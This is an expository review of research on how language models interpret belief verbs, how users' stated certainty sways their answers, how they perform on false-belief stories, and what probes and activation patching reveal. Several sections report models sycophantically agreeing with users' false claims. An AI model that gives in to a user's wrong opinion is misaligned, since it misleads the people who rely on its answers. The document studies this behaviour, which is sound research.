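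When users stated a false belief with "I believe", Gemma 3 4B confirmed that they held it 79% of the time, while the larger Qwen 3.5 9B did so only 35% of the time. The smaller model did better, so limited capacity doesn't explain the difference. Differences in training seem a more likely cause.

The distinction also makes success harder to interpret. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that high accuracy doesn't establish competence if a shallow heuristic could have produced it. This applies to the models' 80.7% accuracy on false claims, because they may not check facts and could have reached that score by matching words.

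*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words, and for its performance in its answers to prompts. By that standard, Nguyen and Salim compared performance under two prompts and did not measure competence directly.

Part of the disagreement is about what "competence" should include. Most of the ten models have a good deal of it if it only means being able to give the right answer under some prompt. If it also requires consistent answers when the wording changes, a gap that moves from +50 to −15 is evidence against their competence, even though an instruction can remove many of the errors.

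### How certainty lowered GPT-3's accuracy

In Nguyen and Salim's experiment, the truth of X should not have affected the answer. Other researchers study the reverse, whether the wording of a belief changes what the model itself accepts as true. Nguyen and Salim adapted their expressions from an early study of this kind, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023). Zhou and colleagues added 50 phrases to the end of trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and let the model finish the sentence. The capital of France is the same however sure the speaker sounds, so the phrase should not have affected accuracy.

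Phrases expressing certainty or doubt affected GPT-3's accuracy a great deal. Across four sets of questions, the model was right 47% of the time after phrases that weakened a claim and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. On one set of trivia questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy was particularly low after factive verbs. On questions about capital cities, it was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. GPT-4's accuracy varied less on the trivia set, at 77.1% after factive verbs and 82.1% after non-factive ones.

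Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a large collection of text used to train language models. In its question-and-answer forums, people who asked questions wrote "I'm sure" and "It must be" 280 times per million words, while people who answered wrote them 104 times. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 was imitating this pattern, so after "I'm certain it's" it may have continued like someone who needed help. If so, the phrase affected the model because of who tends to use it in forums, not because of what it means.

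Accuracy also tended to drop when a phrase stated 100% certainty instead of 90%. Zhou and colleagues found that writers often use "100%" in phrases like "I'm not 100% sure". Of 100 examples they read, only 3 expressed complete certainty.

Nguyen and Salim describe the drop they found with "100% confident" as consistent with this finding, but the cause is probably different. If the phrase made models draw on text by uncertain writers, answers about true claims should have gotten worse too, but they hardly changed. A tendency to correct people who are completely sure of something false fits the results better.

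### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

GPT-3 had to finish the speaker's sentence, so the experiment did not show whether it would accept a claim from someone else. EoBench, Du and colleagues' dataset of falsehoods worded in 19 ways, tests this directly with 65,778 items. A model counts as persuaded only if it affirms the falsehood and also denies the fact, which rules out a model that says "yes" to everything.

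Du and colleagues kept only the facts that a model got right when nobody had contradicted them. Two of the 18 models knew too few, which left 16. The researchers then calculated a context-following rate:

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

C is the number of items where the model accepted the false claim and rejected the fact, and M is the number where it did the opposite. Inconsistent pairs of answers don't count.

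| More persuasive than chance would predict | Less persuasive than chance would predict |
|---|---|
| Talking as if to a child | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany...") |
| Commands ("Remember that...") | Belief reports ("My brother believes...") |
| Formal language | Weak claims ("might be") |
| Appeals to authority | Questions ("Isn't London...?") |
| Suppositions ("Suppose...") | |
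| Emotional appeals | |

Much of this ranking makes sense if the models took account of what the words mean. A reference book is better evidence than a brother's opinion, and "might be" gives a listener little reason to change their mind. But speaking formally or as if to a child adds no evidence about capitals, so a model that is swayed by either is more likely to be reacting to style.

Some of the apparent persuasion may be the model going along with a supposition. If a user says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" can be a correct answer within the supposition. The items about tone also differ in other ways. For instance, one child-directed example asks where the French king lives and replies "That's right, in London!", so the model has to infer the claim about the capital. The ranking shows which wordings tended to score higher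 across models, but not by how much.

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the false claims less often. But in several groups of models, the wording of the claim made more difference as model size increased. This suggests that the larger models stuck to what they had learned and also responded more selectively to how the user worded the claim.

Factive verbs can also lead a listener to accept a false claim, because they present it as settled. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models questions in German about things that had never happened. One question was whether a party resented the fact that its politician had held a language course at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in 84% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%.

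GPT-4o accepted false assumptions most often when a factive verb introduced them. But the type of trigger did not significantly predict acceptance once the researchers controlled for other features of the question, so there is only weak evidence that factive verbs are especially misleading for models.

### When the question changes as well

A user's opinion can also sway a model's answer to an open question. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, adding right or wrong user opinions in 21 wordings. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one.

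The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was wrong, it lowered average accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. The next most effective wording, which credited the answer to an expert, lowered it by 16 points. Seo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to presenting the opinion as shared by the user and the model.

But this wording also changes the question. The other wordings mostly ask what "you" think, while this one asks what "we" think, which the prompt has just stated. Taken literally, the right answer is X. Seo and colleagues count X as an error when it is false, whereas Nguyen and Salim would count a model as correct for reporting a false belief that the user had stated. Some of the 29 points may therefore come from models that understood the question. Seo and colleagues also tried "We think the answer is X" followed by "What do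 you think the answer is?", which is a fairer test of whether a shared opinion persuades a model.

Changing "I am very sure" to "I am not very sure" leaves the question the same. The user's stated confidence was among the strongest influences, and an opinion from an unsure user was the least persuasive. Accuracy differed by at most 2 points between users who said they were experts in the subject and users who said they were not. That is odd if the models were weighing evidence, because expertise is usually a better reason to trust someone than confidence.

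The models often had good reason to listen to a confident user, since they got only about 57% of the questions right when the user gave no opinion. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models give in to users more often when they were uncertain to begin with. It uses the term "pure sycophancy" only for cases where a model was completely certain and gave in anyway. A model that changes its answer after "I am very sure" may therefore be reacting to the wording or taking a sensible hint about something it doesn't know.

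Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoided the need for a right answer by pairing each nudge with its opposite, such as "I'm certain it's A" and "I'm certain it's not A". Their score is:

S = log₁₀ [ P(A | nudge towards A) / P(A | nudge away from A) ]

A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose A ten times as often when the user favoured it. The scores of six models generally rose with how certain the user sounded. When Llama 4 Scout had to pick the better of two texts and the nudge was a command, its score rose from 0.28 for tentative nudges (choosing A about twice as often when nudged towards it) to 1.83 for certain ones (about 68 times as often). Nudges phrased as questions had almost no effect on its choices.

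Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others, including Llama. A longer procedure, which gave ten worked examples and had the model consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, worked better in most models. So an instruction does not always make a model set the user's wording aside. Nguyen and Salim's instruction not to fact-check did have a large and consistent effect, but it made clear what the question was about, whereas "Do not be sycophantic" only names a fault to avoid.

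### Recognising a cue and acting on it

If a change of wording doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have missed the cue, or it may have recognised the cue and not used it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured recognition and use separately in 500 invented scenarios. The cues were facts about sources, such as how often each had been right before, rather than attitude verbs.

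In one set of items, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in only four of eight. The model has to say which source has the better record. In a separate conversation, it has to choose between their reports. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else the same and ask again. If the sources report A and B, the influence of the records is:

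influence = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

| Model | Identifies the better source | Influence on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All five models could identify the more reliable source, but only GPT-6 Sol always sided with it. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, since the scenarios never reveal which report is true. Still, someone who has to choose when everything else is equal has good reason to side with the source that has been right more often. Qwen3.8-27B's score of zero therefore looks like a failure to use a difference in reliability that it could identify.

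The models that ignored the records often relied on something else. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent evidence or repeated the same observation, which is sensible to consider. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 43.7 points depending on the order of the reports in the text, even though the order was not evidence for either.

A model could also explain an attitude verb correctly but misread it in use. For example, it might say that people can believe false things, yet treat Ann's belief as fact when it answers a question about the bridge. A test that asked only for the explanation would overestimate how well the model reads, while the bridge question alone would not show why it failed.

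Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use what they had recognised. For Qwen3.5-27B, the influence of the records was 1.0 point with the original text. Adding a passage that restated the relevant facts raised it to 25.6, while irrelevant text of similar length had almost no effect. Arranging the facts in a structured list did not increase it further, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B responded similarly, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point throughout.

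The rule raises the same doubt as the ban on fact-checking, because it gives the model a method for reaching its answer. The restatement is better evidence of an ability the model had not been using, because it adds no facts or advice.

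## False-belief stories and small changes to them

Unlike KaBLE's confirmation questions, a false-belief task doesn't state the belief it asks about, so a model has to infer it from what a character has seen:

- John puts the cat in the basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work. John comes home. Where will he look for the cat?

The answer is the basket, because John was away when Mark moved the cat. Neither the story nor the question contains an attitude verb such as "know" or "believe", so a model can't find the answer by applying a rule about those words. A model that just reports where the cat is will also get it wrong.

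Psychologists have used false-belief stories since the 1980s to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. This version is called the unexpected transfer task. In the unexpected contents task, Sam finds a closed bag that is labeled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate.

In both tasks the character is always wrong, so a program can answer correctly by naming the place where the object used to be, or the contents given on the label, without considering what anyone saw.

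### Kosinski's results and Ullman's changes

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. But in every story the character held a false belief, so the shortcut would have scored 100%.

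In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of the stories in eight ways. Each change either removed the character's reason for making the mistake or shifted the question to someone who knew the truth. GPT-3.5 completed sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of" or "John will look for the cat in the". The table shows the probability it assigned to the wrong answer.

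| Change | After "believes" or "thinks" | After "loves eating" or "will look for" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark tells John that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
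| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 mostly answered as if nothing had changed. It favored the right answer only once, when it completed "She loves eating" after the story about the transparent bag. An accidental double space in that prompt made "chocolate" the more likely answer instead.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, even though it scores 99%.

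The verb may also have affected the answers, because the wrong answer was more probable after "believes" or "thinks" in all eight rows. Eight items are too few to establish this, and the answer after "loves eating" depends on taste as well as belief. Some of the altered stories also kept a sentence that could mislead a reader. The story with transparent containers still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This can be true even if he sees the cat in the box, but a reader could take it as a hint that he doesn't know where the cat is.

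### The same changes on a larger scale

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's changes to all of Kosinski's stories that they fitted, which gave 183 test items. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to hints from its owner.

On the original transfer stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5%. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes. A stronger tendency in GPT-4 to name the old location would produce this pattern, because it would raise scores on the original stories and lower them on the altered ones. GPT-4 scored 83.3% when a trusted person had told the character about the move, so it didn't name the old location in every story.

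In another test, ChatGPT seems to have added part of the familiar plot to the story. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while they are in the same room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move, although there is no mention of her leaving or looking away.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow heuristics, and they suggest two possible causes. People seldom write down what is obvious, so stories in which a character simply sees the truth are rare in training data. Training to be helpful may also teach models to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character can't read.

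### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski responded with a stricter test, published in 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each of the 40 tasks now had eight versions. One was the false-belief story, and three were controls in which the character had no reason to be wrong. In the controls for the cat story, John watches the move, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. The other four repeated these with the two locations swapped.

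For each of a task's eight versions, a model had to complete one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief. It got credit for the task only if all 16 answers were right. A program that assumes the character is always wrong would solve none of the tasks, and one that guesses at random between two answers would solve about one in 65,000. The new sentences about belief avoid the words "believes" and "thinks". In one, Sam phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the model has to fill in what the bag contains.

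GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, which he compares to the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

Kosinski also objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model fails. Shapira and colleagues' larger set mostly resolves this problem. Kosinski's other objection is that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. It might not understand transparency, just as poor children have missed a question on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was.

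GPT-4 scored 75% on Kosinski's tasks but near zero on stories with transparent containers. These results are consistent because Kosinski's controls didn't include transparent containers. In his version, Sam opens the bag and looks inside.

### What GPT-4 missed about the transparent container

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) looked for the step at which models go wrong. They took 14 stories about a transparent container with a false label and added or changed a few words at a time. GPT-4 answered each version 20 times, choosing between the contents and the label.

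| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ...and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| ...and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| ...and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Replacing "transparent" with a plainer word made no difference. This counts against Kosinski's suggestion about that concept but doesn't rule it out. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise the contents. On this account, GPT-4 could reason about the character's belief once it had that fact.

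A less favorable reading is that the last version no longer requires the model to infer a belief from what the character could see, because "recognizes what is inside" almost states what she knows. A model could pass it with a rule linking "recognizes" to the true contents. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the character recognized what the label said, so the word alone was not enough, but a rule that also checked what she recognized would fit both results. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording, so failure to make the inference does not explain most of its errors.

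### Reasoning models on altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four reasoning models on new stories because the models might have seen Ullman's in training. The results cover seven of his eight changes, with two questions for each. A response earned full credit if the answer and the reasoning were both right, and half credit if it came close or the model corrected itself when asked why.

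| Model | Five other changes | Transfer story, transparent containers | Transfer story, "on" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

All five models got full marks on ordinary first-order false-belief stories. The altered stories were harder, but reasoning helped Claude with most of them. Without reasoning, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it would believe it contained shoes. When asked why, it noted that he had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that reasoning helps models find a solution more reliably but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

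They suggest that the last two changes are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Another possible explanation is that Claude recognised the familiar plot and missed the change. In the "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu could see it on his return. Claude summarised this as a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It had no such trouble with the transparent container in the contents task, which also depends on what someone can see. The summary fits the second explanation, though it may not reflect how Claude reached its answer.

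The expected answer is also debatable. Someone who comes home may walk straight to where they left something before noticing it elsewhere, so testing people on the same stories would help check the answer. More capable models have since been released, but no results for them on these stories appear to have been published.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

Much of this dispute concerns a few commercial models whose makers disclose little about their training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* instead tested 41 models with public weights from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. They ranged in size up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

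In one of its 12 scenarios, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each scenario had 16 versions, which made 192 passages. The versions varied four things:

- whether the character was present for the move
- whether the last sentence began like "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the"
- which location came first in the passage
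- which location came last

Each location appeared twice in every passage. The researchers used every combination of these features, so a program gets exactly half the answers right if it always names the old location, always names the first location mentioned, or names the old location after "thinks" and the new one after "looks for".

For each passage, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations:

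log odds = log P(old location) − log P(new location)

Positive log odds mean that the model gave the old location a higher probability, which is right only if the character was away. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds were reliably higher when the character had been away than when the character was present. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, little better than chance, and the most accurate, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. The 613 people, who each completed one passage, averaged 82.7%.

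These scores also show how well people and models separated the two kinds of passage, as with the verb templates in HANS. People named the old location about 65 percentage points more often when the character had been away than when the character had been present. For the best model, the difference was about 49 points.

Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a significant difference. The researchers also ran seven other models, most with about 70 billion parameters. The answers of all seven depended on what the character had seen, but the best model scored only 73.4%. Asking a question instead of giving a sentence to complete raised the average for instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62%.

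### The effect of "thinks"

Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for". For people, the estimated odds were about 2.8 times as high. This tendency helps when the character was away during the move, because the old location is then the right answer, but it leads to errors when the character watched the move.

The proposed cause is that "thinks" weakly suggests that the claim following it is false, an effect linguists call an anti-presupposition. A speaker who believed the wine was in the fridge could have said that David "knows" it is there. A reader who knows the wine is in the fridge may therefore expect "David thinks the wine is in the" to end with "garage", even if David watched Marta move it.

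The word "thinks" affected people more than it affected 49% of the models, while what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. The researchers conclude that patterns in language could in principle explain the first effect in people but not the second.

The difference is plausible. If writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims, a model can learn that association from the words around the verb. To use what David has seen, the model has to connect his absence with the move and keep his view separate from the facts. The researchers suggest that this requires representing the situation, which may be harder to learn from text alone.

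The conclusion is limited because people may not have acquired the "thinks" effect from text, even though text-trained models can show the same effect. The models' estimates also ranged so widely, from a strong effect to a reversed one, that nearly any plausible human value would have fallen within that range. "Thinks" and "looks for" differ in other ways too. A person can look in several places, including the right one, so part of the effect could come from "looks for".

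The second half of the conclusion depends on the choice of models. Larger models did better, and the researchers left out the leading closed models, which might match people. A match wouldn't settle whether language statistics are enough, because companies disclose little about how they train those models. The 41 models were trained on far more text than any person encounters, yet their answers depended less than people's on what the character had seen.

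### Should a model answer like people or reason like them?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind is about what "having" it means. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it computes them the same way. A model could do the first without the second, just as a lookup table can give the same products as a person without multiplying. Claims that models have theory of mind mostly rest on matching answers, while researchers alter the stories to find out whether a model uses a different method from people.

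They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass, but this wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

Ullman had already used similar reasoning against Kosinski's dilemma that if models pass these tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. A test can be valid for children but not for language models, because researchers know other things about children, including that they learn from far less language. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following animal research, where researchers gradually build a case from many tests that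 rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

Hu and colleagues favor comparing computations because nobody can test every behavior that theory of mind makes possible, and because a company can train a model on the items it failed, which raises the model's score without changing its method. In 2023, Ullman apologised for "shooting future researchers in the foot" by publishing his stories. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that no longer change.

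Psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others believe. People may apply a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or react directly to cues in behavior. So there is no settled account of human reasoning to compare a model's computation with.

Altered stories also don't reliably show which method a model uses, because the changes can make a story harder for other reasons. The transparent-bag story requires some knowledge of everyday physics. One of Shapira and colleagues' stories says that a hard drive is "confusingly" labeled, which may lead a reader to expect that someone will be confused even after her boss explains what is on it. Hu and colleagues cite *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* as evidence that people also do worse on altered stories, although still much better than models. Shapira and colleagues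 are therefore too strict in holding that a model lacks theory of mind in general if it fails even one such task.

Matching people's answers is not a simple standard either, because people make mistakes. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 predicted that 80% to 85% of people would choose the original container in a story with four containers, but 59% to 71% did. About half of its written explanations cited findings from studies that typically used only two containers.

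A model can have epistemic competence without computing as people do, but correct answers to familiar stories are not enough. For example, a model could answer from a record of who was present at each event. People may not do this, but the model would still be using the whole passage, and its answers would change if a character saw the object being moved. A model that names the old location whenever the plot looks familiar would lack this competence.

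In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that some of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's attention heads, components that pass information between words, track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. They do this for false beliefs and for photographs that no longer match the scene, where nobody's perspective matters. The model therefore seems to solve false-belief stories partly with a mechanism that isn't specific to minds, though it may also have mechanisms that are.

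## Evidence from inside the model

A model that keeps track of who saw what and a model that reacts to familiar words can give the same answer to a false-belief story. If the model is open, researchers can examine how it computed the answer. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The activations at the last word of the prompt determine what the model writes next.

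### Reading a belief with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property of the text from a model's activations. For example, they might run a thousand stories through a model, record its activations at the last word, and label each story by whether the character is right about where the cat is. The usual kind of probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

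probability of "right" = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's and b are values the probe learns, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new stories, the activations contain information about the character's belief, or about something correlated with it in those stories.

A probe trained to detect from a model's activations whether a character is right could be detecting the verb instead. If "knows" appears whenever the character is right and "thinks" whenever the character is wrong, the probe can score perfectly this way, because the activations carry information about the words in the text. To check, a researcher can use each verb equally often with right and wrong characters. A probe that detects only the verb will then score at chance.

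Another control gives the probe only each word's initial embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word before the model combines it with the surrounding words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used this control to test an earlier claim that models can monitor which of two conflicting beliefs dominates in them. Probes given only the initial embeddings of the names involved did at least as well as the models themselves. The labels could largely be predicted from the names alone, as they could from the hypotheses in SNLI.

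Researchers more often shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which shows whether it can succeed by memorising but not whether it relies on a verb cue. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From the activations at a color word, their probe classified the color as Anna's belief or the reality with perfect accuracy, which fell to near chance with shuffled labels. But one clause contains "believes" and the other "in reality", so the probe may have detected only those words.

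### Changing the activations

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers make a causal intervention, changing some of the activations to see whether the answer changes. They may copy activations from one text into the model's run on another (patching) or add the same set of numbers to the activations every time (steering). As a control, they make a random change of the same size.

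Even a successful intervention doesn't show what the changed activations represent. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this point about an experiment in which adding the activations for a name changed a model's reports about its beliefs. The model could have been responding to the name itself. Researchers therefore need pairs of texts for which following word cues and tracking beliefs would lead to different results.

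### What Noor believes about the milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a story in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and trained probes to detect whether it was true and whether Noor believed it.

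| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true, and Noor believes it | false, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | true, but Noor doesn't believe it | false, but Noor believes it |

This design controls for simple word cues. "Does not see" appears equally often with statements that Noor believes and statements that she doesn't, and so does each kind of milk. A probe has to combine both cues to read her belief.

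In Mistral 7B, many attention heads carried information about what was true in the story. Predictions of the character's belief from most heads were no better than chance, but predictions from a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about similar stories from BigToM, a set of false-belief tasks.

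| Steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, towards "it is false" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
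| DeepSeek 7B, towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction that the probe had learned for the character's belief alone had almost no effect. The combined direction had a large effect, but accuracy fell when the character had seen the change, so part of the effect was a general push towards the outdated answer. The share of stories with both versions answered correctly hardly changed for DeepSeek but nearly doubled for Mistral. A uniform push could also explain Mistral's gain, if Mistral already distinguished the two versions but favoured the answer that matched reality too strongly in both.

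Zhu and colleagues also applied the combined direction from the belief questions to other tasks. When Mistral predicted what a character who missed the change would do next, its accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. When it inferred a character's belief from an action, accuracy rose from 22% to 38% for characters who had missed the change but fell from 91% to 73% for those who had seen it. The questions were different, but the stories came from the same benchmark, so these results are only a modest test of new wording.

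*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, summarises research in which models' representations of other people's beliefs changed when researchers varied the prompt, even in ways that should not matter. The models' representations of what is true changed little.

### Looking back to find the drink

Zhu and colleagues located information about beliefs but not the steps that produce an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one of its stories, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it filled.

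They propose that the model works roughly as follows:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks of the character and container in the question to look back and find the matching drink's mark.
4. It uses that mark to look back again and fetch the drink itself.

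To test the last two steps, the researchers patched the model, replacing activations at the end of the prompt with activations from another story. The right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the right answer to the other story was "tea", the first drink mentioned there. Patching after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea", as it would if the model had already retrieved the drink. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which makes sense if the patched activations represented "the first drink".

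Some stories also state whether one character can observe the other. Researchers took the activations for that sentence from a story where the character can observe the other and patched them into a story where the character can't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

The question always contains "believe", so a rule about that verb can't explain these changes. The model stored who did what and used that record to answer. But nobody in these restaurant stories is mistaken, because each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. The same record could therefore answer questions about who handled which drink. Prakash and colleagues also used only 80 items per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly. They report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs.

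### Separating the belief from the color

Steele and colleagues tested texts in which belief and reality conflict, as with Anna's cup. The model had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, they found one component that holds a color and another that selects whose color to report.

Patching the component that holds the color changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. The probe had found information about the difference between belief and reality at the color words, but the model did not use this component to choose between them.

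Whether the model named the cup's real color or the color Anna believed it to be depended on a component at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues replaced that component's activations with ones from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different color. Every time, a model that would have named the cup's real color then named the color Anna believed it to be, not the color from the other text. The patch had therefore switched the model from answering about the cup to answering about Anna's belief, without supplying the color.

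They also removed the component instead of replacing it. In OLMo 2 7B, this reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component had almost no effect. The removal test matters because a search can find a component that controls the answer when patched, even though the model doesn't normally rely on it.

The most relevant result for the verb is that a component found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not detect only one word. However, a component that responds to a list of belief verbs would pass the same test. Steele and colleagues ran this check on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some sensitivity to the words is also legitimate, because "Anna thinks" and "In fact" should lead to different answers.

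Another set of their stories leaves more for the model to infer. Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases, although the verb in the question stayed the same.

### A mechanism that also works for photographs

Sahin and colleagues removed mental verbs altogether. They used matching examples in which something preserves an old state of affairs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she has left. In another, someone photographs the truck before the move. In a piece of computer code, a program copies a list before changing the original.

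The researchers recorded how activations in 22 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, then used the difference to steer the model's answers about Alice. The difference from belief stories shifted the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by 20.9 towards the other location, compared with 23.2 for photographs and 15.6 for code. The code contains no "believes" or "thinks", so these heads can't just be detecting mental verbs.

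The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On the photograph stories, steering with the difference from belief stories had 68% of the effect of steering with the photograph stories' own difference. On code, the figure was 36%. The stories also follow a few fixed patterns, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be using a strategy that would fail on more varied stories.

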